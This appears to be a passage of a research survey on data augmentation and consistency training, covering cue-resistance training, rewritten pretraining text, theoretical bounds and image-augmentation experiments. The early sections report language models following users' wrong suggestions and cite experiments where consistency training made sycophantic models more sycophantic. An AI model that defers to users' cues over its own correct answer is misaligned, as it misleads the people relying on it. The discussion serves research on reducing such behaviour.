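| A suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 3% |
| The question "Are you sure?" | 50% | 17% |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 10% |
| An irrelevant fact | 14% | 6% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 59% |
| The order of the options | 51% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43% | 27% |

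The training therefore carried over to new cues, but very unevenly. Further fine-tuning on plain prompts alone lowered the average to 38%, so part of the gain didn't come from the cues. Varied wording also helped, since training on many phrasings of the suggestion reduced the effect of untrained influences by 37%, compared with 20% for a single phrasing. The effect of option order may have persisted because reordering adds no text for the model to ignore.

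*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four consistency methods, including the two above, on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. A user's suggestion can be informative, much like the habitat in a wildlife photograph, but the training loss is lowest when the model ignores it completely.

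The cue's position also mattered. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal values removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training with cues in several positions improved results for cues at the end, but in one model it halved the benefit for cues at the start. As with Azulay and Weiss's shifted photographs, the models became invariant mainly to changes that appeared in the training copies.

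Gupta and colleagues also identified a few components that carry cues to the answer. When they reset these components to their values on the plain prompt, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared, much as in the untrained models. This suggests that training reduced the mechanism's effect without removing it. The models had only 2 and 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues point to an alternative by Wang and colleagues, in which the cue is right half the time and the model is rewarded for correct answers. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right.

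### Errors and habits from the rewriting model

Language models now rewrite training text on a large scale. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common forms of rewriting, which turn web pages into clear, well-organised prose or into questions and answers. The rewriting model does not need to be large. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports better results with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter than with an earlier method that used a 70-billion-parameter one, at as little as one-thirtieth of the cost.

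A model trained on rewritten text can outperform the model that rewrote it. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), a model whose training text was 32% rewritten predicted 10 of 16 kinds of web text better than the rewriter, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. This is plausible because the facts come mainly from the original documents, and the rewriter only has to restate them.

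The rewriter may restate facts wrongly, however. Suppose a document gives a birth year as 1932, but the rewriter has learned 1923 from other text and writes 1923 in all five copies. If training gives the original and each copy equal weight, the prediction with the lowest loss assigns the wrong year a probability of five sixths. Random errors would do less damage because the copies would seldom contain the same wrong year. More copies reinforce a systematic error, even though they make a correctly stated fact easier to retrieve.

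There is some evidence of such distortion. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) trained existing models further on Portuguese text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, rewriting good text raised the average score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor text raised it by only 0.5. In a smaller model, rewriting sometimes slightly lowered scores on general knowledge, and the study suggests that it occasionally altered facts. The experiments used only one rewriting model and didn't measure factual changes directly. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) addresses this risk by rewarding the rewriter for staying faithful to the source document instead of adding its own knowledge.

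A model can also inherit weaknesses from the model that wrote its target answers. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist suggested answers, using targets from GPT-3.5, a much older model. Its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, but only to 89.1% when it trained on its own answers. In the refusal experiments, where the targets came from the previous version of Gemini, the damage was much smaller and less consistent. The age and quality of the source model may explain the difference, though the two tasks also differed.

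Training a model on its own answers avoids passing on another model's weaknesses but can reinforce the ones it already has. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to plain prompts are already unsafe. Gupta and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

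## How closely augmented data must resemble real data

Realistic inputs and correct labels are separate requirements for augmented data. A rewritten biography can read naturally but give the wrong birth year, and an image that blends a dog with a truck can improve a classifier even though it resembles no real photograph. The harm from failing either requirement depends on how much real data the engineer has, because augmentation reduces an error that shrinks as real data grows but can add one that more data doesn't reduce.

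### Less variance, more bias

Suppose a biologist wants to estimate the share of wildlife photographs in which the animal faces left, and the true share is 60%. With *n* photographs, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of 0.24/*n*. If the biologist adds a mirrored copy of every photograph, the estimate is always 50%, with a squared error of 0.01. The two errors are equal at *n* = 24. With fewer photographs, the mirrored estimate is better on average, even though the assumption behind it, that animals face left and right equally often, is false. With more photographs, it is worse. If the true share were 50%, the mirrored estimate would be exactly right with any number of photographs.

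The same holds for any quantity *h*(*X*) calculated from data *X*. Let *h̄*(*X*) be its average over all transformations *g* in a symmetry group. If the true distribution has the symmetry, so that transformed data is as likely as the original, both quantities have the same expected value, and

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(X)] = \mathrm{Var}[\bar h(X)] + E\left[\mathrm{Var}_g\, h(gX)\right]$$

The last term can't be negative, so averaging over orbits never increases the variance. If *h* is the training loss of a fixed model, for example, the averaged loss depends less on which examples the engineer collected. Chen, Dobriban and Lee used this effect in their 2020 theory of augmentation. Bouyahia and colleagues report that the three also showed that averaging lowers the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a function class can fit random labels.

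Without the symmetry, the expected value can change. If *h* is correct on average for a true value *q*, the expected squared error of the averaged version is

$$E\left[(\bar h(X) - q)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}[\bar h(X)] + \left(E[\bar h(X)] - q\right)^2$$

The second term is the squared bias. In the photograph example it is 0.01, however many photographs the biologist collects.

Augmentation can also supply information that the data lacks. Suppose the target is the sum of two inputs, and the only training example is (2, 0) with target 2. Least squares with a vanishingly small penalty on the weights gives the inputs weights of 1 and 0, because nothing in the data shows what the second input does. Adding a copy with the inputs swapped, (0, 2), and the same target makes both weights 1, which is correct. If the true weights were 1 and −1, the copy's target would be wrong, and the error in the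 second weight would grow from 1 to 2. If the true weights were 1 and 3, the copy's target would be equally wrong, but the error in the second weight would shrink from 3 to 2.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, analysed this effect for ridge regression with more input dimensions than examples. They split an altered example into a part that weighted sums of the training inputs can reproduce and a remainder *z* that they can't. If the number of examples *n* is large, the labels have little noise and the alteration preserves them, then adding *z* with a suitably adjusted target reduces the squared error of the estimated weights by about 2(*z*·β)²/(λ*n*), where β is the vector of true weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. An altered copy can be more useful the further it lies from what the training data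 covers, provided its label is right. Mixup blends are weighted sums of training examples, so they have no such remainder and, in this setting, help only by strengthening the penalty relative to the data.

### What the error bounds require and deliver

*Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* proves a limit on how far a model's expected loss on real data can exceed its vicinal risk. The proof assumes that losses stay within a fixed range and that averaging over a vicinity doesn't greatly magnify the differences between functions. The limit has two parts. The first depends on the complexity of the function class and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second is four times a quantity Ω, which measures the largest difference, across a representative set of functions, between the expected loss on real data and the expected loss on the same data after alteration.

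If Ω is negative, the altered data is harder than the real data for all of these functions, and the bound is tighter than the corresponding one for empirical risk. But the altered data doesn't have to be realistic for this to happen. Random labels would also make it harder, and the bound would then be of little use because the vicinal risk would be high. An engineer can't calculate Ω without knowing the true distribution, and the analysis includes no experiments.

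The 2026 analysis by Bouyahia and colleagues bounds the gap between the expected loss on real data and the training loss on augmented data. It requires that extreme losses be rare, both across the augmented data and across the altered copies of any one example. The bound is *c* times the sum of three terms, where *c* reflects how widely the losses vary:

- the divergence between the real distribution *P* and the augmented distribution *P*<sub>aug</sub>, in the form √(2*KL*(*P* ‖ *P*<sub>aug</sub>))
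- how much information the trained model retains about the training set, which counts for less as the training set grows
- how much the model depends on the particular alterations that the software happened to draw.

The divergence term penalises an augmented distribution much more for missing real data than for including impossible data. Suppose half of the training images are ordinary photographs and the other half could never occur. The divergence is then log 2, however bizarre the impossible images are. For an error rate, *c* is at most ½, so this term allows a gap of up to 59 percentage points, which is too loose to show whether the impossible images do harm.

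Bouyahia and colleagues argue that moderate alterations best balance these terms, but their measurements only partly support this. They trained convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing, using increasingly strong rotations and shifts. The bound followed the observed gap, but the divergence made up most of the bound, which rose steadily as the alterations got stronger. Minimising the bound would therefore mean using no augmentation.

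The same happens in their example of estimating the mean of Gaussian data from noisy copies. With 100 one-dimensional examples and no other randomness, the bound is 0.10*c* without augmentation. If the noise has the same variance as the data, the divergence term alone is 0.44*c*. A model with a larger gap may still have a lower loss on real data, but the engineer can't tell from the bound when it does.

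### Training on images that cannot occur

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) tested whether augmented data has to be realistic. They picked one picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and made a new class from all the rotations of each picture. They trained on a random sample of these rotations and tested on other angles. They augmented the training images with horizontal flips or random crops. Rotation alone can't mirror or crop a picture, so these copies could never appear in the test set.

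Flips and random crops both improved accuracy, and crops, which produce many more distinct images, helped a great deal. Crops were also especially useful in a harder test on rotated versions of other CIFAR-10 pictures. For example, a network trained on a single picture of a cat had to recognise rotated pictures of different cats.

The copies in this experiment are impossible, but their labels don't contradict those of any real picture. A mirrored version of the cat picture is not a rotation of any of the other nine pictures, so a network can call it "cat" without making a mistake on real data. An upside-down 6 that is still labelled "6" is more harmful because it looks like a real 9. Guo and colleagues found something similar for mixup, where the most useful blends were easy to recognise as blends.

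The experiment doesn't show why the impossible copies helped. Crops move a picture's details to new positions, so a network can't fit the copies by memorising which pixels are dark. Preventing this memorisation may also help the network with unfamiliar angles. The network had unusually little variety to learn from, with only ten source pictures, so the benefit may be smaller for ordinary datasets.

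### How many real examples an augmentation is worth

Geiping and colleagues also measured the value of augmentations in extra real examples. They trained networks with and without augmentation on subsets of CINIC-10, a dataset of about 200,000 small images, and fitted a smooth curve to each set of accuracies. Let *f*<sub>aug</sub>(*n*) be the accuracy with augmentation on *n* examples, and *f*<sub>ref</sub>(*n*) the accuracy without it. The augmentation is then worth

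$$v(n) = f_{ref}^{-1}(f_{aug}(n)) - n$$

extra examples. If a network trained with augmentation on 50,000 images is as accurate as one trained without it on 150,000, the augmentation is worth 100,000 images.

That was roughly the peak value of TrivialAugment, which applies one alteration drawn at random from a list of 14, along with flips and crops. TrivialAugment lost value faster than milder augmentations as the dataset grew, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that such varied but unrealistic alterations become a hindrance with enough data. Horizontal flips had less value on small datasets but kept it longer, up to about 350,000 images, a figure that comes from extending the fitted curves beyond the size of the actual dataset.

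The pattern resembles the wildlife example, in which mirrored copies helped with fewer than 24 photographs and hurt with more. Augmentation also helped wider networks more than narrower ones, and it helped ConvMixer, a general-purpose design, more than the Swin transformer, which has many features designed for images. This fits Chapelle and colleagues' view that the choice of vicinity matters most when the function class is large.

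Geiping and colleagues replaced each image with a fixed number of altered versions made in advance, to separate the effect of the copies' variety from that of their realism. With one TrivialAugment version per image, the network trained on as many images as before, but they were less realistic, and accuracy on ordinary test images fell. With two or four versions per image, the added variety more than made up for this drop.

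The results changed when the test images differed from the training images. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 look almost the same, but their creators processed the images slightly differently. On CIFAR-10 test images, training on even a single altered version of each image worked better than training on the originals once the training set exceeded 75,000 images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using a single altered version of each image raised accuracy more than adding almost any number of extra originals. This is possible because accuracy without augmentation levels off as the training set grows. If it levels off below the accuracy that augmentation achieves, no amount of ordinary data can make up the difference. Part of the gain may come from alterations that resemble the test corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues found with other augmentations.

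### Affinity, diversity and regularisation

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an augmentation's value depends on two measurable properties, affinity and diversity, and concluded that a good augmentation should score well on both. Geiping and colleagues describe affinity as how well a model trained without the augmentation performs on altered validation images, and diversity as the ratio of the training loss with the augmentation to the loss without it. If the augmentation raises the training loss from 0.1 to 0.3, its diversity is 3.

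Affinity differs from realism, since a mirrored picture that could never occur has high affinity if an ordinary model still recognises it. The rotation experiment therefore counts against the idea that copies must look like real data, but not against affinity, which Geiping and colleagues didn't measure there. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett provided more direct evidence against judging augmentations by realism in 2022, when they found that how much an augmentation deforms the data distribution can't measure its value.

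Lin and colleagues offered a different account in 2024, in which augmentation acts as what Bouyahia and colleagues call "implicit spectral regularization". A linear model shows what this means. If an alteration moves an input by a random amount with mean zero and covariance matrix *C*, the expected squared error is

$$E\left[(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2\right] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + w^{\top}Cw$$

For Gaussian noise, *C* is σ² times the identity matrix, and the penalty is the one in ridge regression. Other alterations penalise some directions more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 multiplies the first input's weight by 4/4.25, or 0.94, and the second's by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Setting each input to zero half of the time and doubling it otherwise shrinks both weights by half. The resulting copies look nothing like real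 data, but their penalty shrinks the weights of high-variance and low-variance inputs by the same proportion. Such a penalty lowers the model's variance by making the weights depend less on chance patterns in the sample, but it adds bias by shrinking weights that should be large. Lin and colleagues found that the added bias can cancel the benefit.

Geiping and colleagues found that training with a single altered version of each image hurt performance on ordinary test images but improved it on corrupted ones. Affinity and diversity don't depend on the final test data, so they are the same in both cases and can't predict both results. A complete account has to include how the test data differs from the training data.

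They also compared flip augmentation with three ways of making a network exactly invariant to flips, including averaging its outputs for an image and its mirror image. Augmentation did better on small and medium datasets, and the invariant networks caught up as the dataset grew. Since the invariant networks already had the symmetry built in, this suggests that the random copies also act as a regulariser, which matters less when data is plentiful.

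Further experiments varied the randomness while keeping the type of alteration the same. Some runs drew new copies of each image throughout training, while others reused four fixed copies. Some also averaged the updates from several copies of an image, which reduces the randomness of each step. With more randomness late in training, networks ended in flatter minima, where a random change to the weights has to be larger before the loss rises to 1.0. For the weaker augmentations, flatter minima correlated with a higher value in extra examples, but flatness may not be what makes the networks more accurate.

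In the linear version of the spectral account, the formula above depends only on the mean and covariance of an alteration, so two kinds of noise that match on both must have the same effect. Deep networks are more sensitive to the kind of noise. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on uniform noise left a network near chance on salt-and-pepper noise, although they didn't match the mean and covariance of the two. Regularisation explains how unrealistic copies can help, but different kinds of unrealistic copies can still have different effects.

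### Choosing a vicinity from data

If we chose how far to rotate images by minimizing the training loss, we would usually end up with no rotation. A flexible network can already fit the original images almost perfectly, and rotated copies give it more to fit. Adding them may improve predictions on new images, but the training loss doesn't measure that.

Augerino, a method that Benton and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a reward for wider vicinities. Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, describe how it works. During training, it rotates each image by a random angle between −θ and θ, and it learns θ together with the network's weights *w* by minimising

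$$E_g\left[\ell(f_w(gx), y)\right] - \lambda\theta^2$$

where λ sets the size of the reward. Suppose λ is 0.05, and the average loss stays flat until θ reaches 90 degrees and then rises by 0.4 per radian. The reward grows by 2λθ per radian, which is at most 0.31 for any angle up to 180 degrees, so θ stops at 90 degrees. At test time, the software averages the network's outputs over several rotated copies of the image.

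A single θ is a compromise between classes. Mahan and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by any angle, except for 6s and 9s, which they rotated by at most 45 degrees. Augerino learned a θ of about 119 degrees for all classes, enough to turn some 6s nearly into 9s. Mahan and colleagues' version learns a separate range for each class. Labels aren't available at test time, so it first classifies the unaltered image and then uses the range for the predicted class.

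They compared the two methods in four experiments, testing on images that varied in the same way as the training images.

| Images | One range for all classes | Separate range for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by any angle, 6s and 9s by at most 45 degrees | 96.90% | 97.49% |
| Digits rotated by at most 30, 45 or 60 degrees depending on the class, 0s unrotated | 98.55% | 98.18% |
| CIFAR-10, with random brightness changes in half of the classes | 77.27% | 73.39% |
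| Ten unaltered CIFAR-100 classes | 77.6% | 72.5% |

The separate ranges improved accuracy only in the first experiment, where some rotations made two classes look alike. They did help in particular cases, such as in the last experiment, where the class-specific method recognised crabs better at every angle. Mahan and colleagues suggest that larger networks and longer training could close the remaining gap. Class-specific alterations may also create a misleading clue. If the software turns only crabs upside down, the network can learn that anything upside down is a crab, even a house.

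The learned ranges also show that these methods find alterations that don't conflict with the labels, whether or not those alterations occur in the data. In the second experiment, the 0s were never rotated, but the method learned a wide range for them, as it did for 1s and 8s. A rotated 0 still looks like a 0, so widening its range earned the reward without increasing the loss. The method also learned a surprisingly narrow range for 7s, which Mahan and colleagues couldn't explain.

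*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) uses a constraint instead of a reward. Its method minimises the loss on the original images while requiring the average loss on altered copies to stay below a limit ε. The software gives the altered copies a weight γ, which rises when their loss exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. If γ reaches zero, training continues without augmentation. To favour difficult copies, the method draws an alteration at random, considers two replacements in turn, and is more likely to accept one that gives a higher loss.

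With a wide range of possible alterations and a fairly small network, Hounie and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 96.32% with TrivialAugment to 97.05% on CIFAR-10, and from 79.86% to 81.19% on CIFAR-100. On photographed house numbers, accuracy fell slightly, from 98.11% to 98.01%. The engineer still has to choose the set of alterations and the limit ε. Hounie and colleagues set ε by testing several values on held-out images, so the information missing from the training loss comes from other labelled data. If those images come from the same source as the training set, the engineer can't use them to tell which alterations would help in a new domain.

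Wu and colleagues also select difficult copies. They make several altered versions of each example and train on those with the highest loss. Compared with choosing alterations at random, this improved accuracy by 0.59 points on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 1.54 on ImageNet. But a high loss can mean either that the network has something to learn from a copy or that the copy's label is wrong. As training went on, the method increasingly chose combinations such as mixup followed by a contrast change, which produced images that the network couldn't learn.

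### Estimating errors without labels

Vicinities are also useful after training, when a hospital wants to know how well a classifier works on its own images but has no labels for them. If an alteration preserves the correct label and the classifier gives different answers for an image and its altered copy, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Let *d* be the share of images for which the two answers differ, and let *e* and *e*′ be the error rates on the originals and the copies. Then

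$$\frac{e+e'}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

This holds for any images, however unlike the training data, as long as the alteration preserves the label. In Azulay and Weiss's experiments, a one-pixel alteration changed one ResNet50's answer for 14% of normally cropped photographs and 29% of shrunken ones on a black background. We can conclude without any labels that its average error rate across the originals and altered copies was at least 7% for the cropped photographs and 14.5% for the shrunken ones. The true rates were probably much higher, since networks of this type usually misclassify about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

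Disagreement gives only a minimum error rate, because a classifier can be consistently wrong. Gerken and Kessel's clothing classifiers changed their answer for about 20% of rotated digits, which implies an error rate of at least 10%, but every answer was wrong because the classifiers could only name clothes. Their ensembles changed their answer for only about 5%, which lowers the minimum to 2.5% even though the answers were no more accurate. Training on rotated copies makes a classifier more consistent under rotation, so disagreement reveals fewer of its errors. An alteration not used in training may reveal more.

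To get an estimate instead of a minimum, the hospital could measure agreement and accuracy on several labelled datasets, fit a curve relating the two, and use it to predict accuracy from the agreement on its own images. This assumes that the same relationship holds for the hospital's images. The assumption fails for a clothing classifier applied to digits, which would get a high estimate even though it is always wrong.
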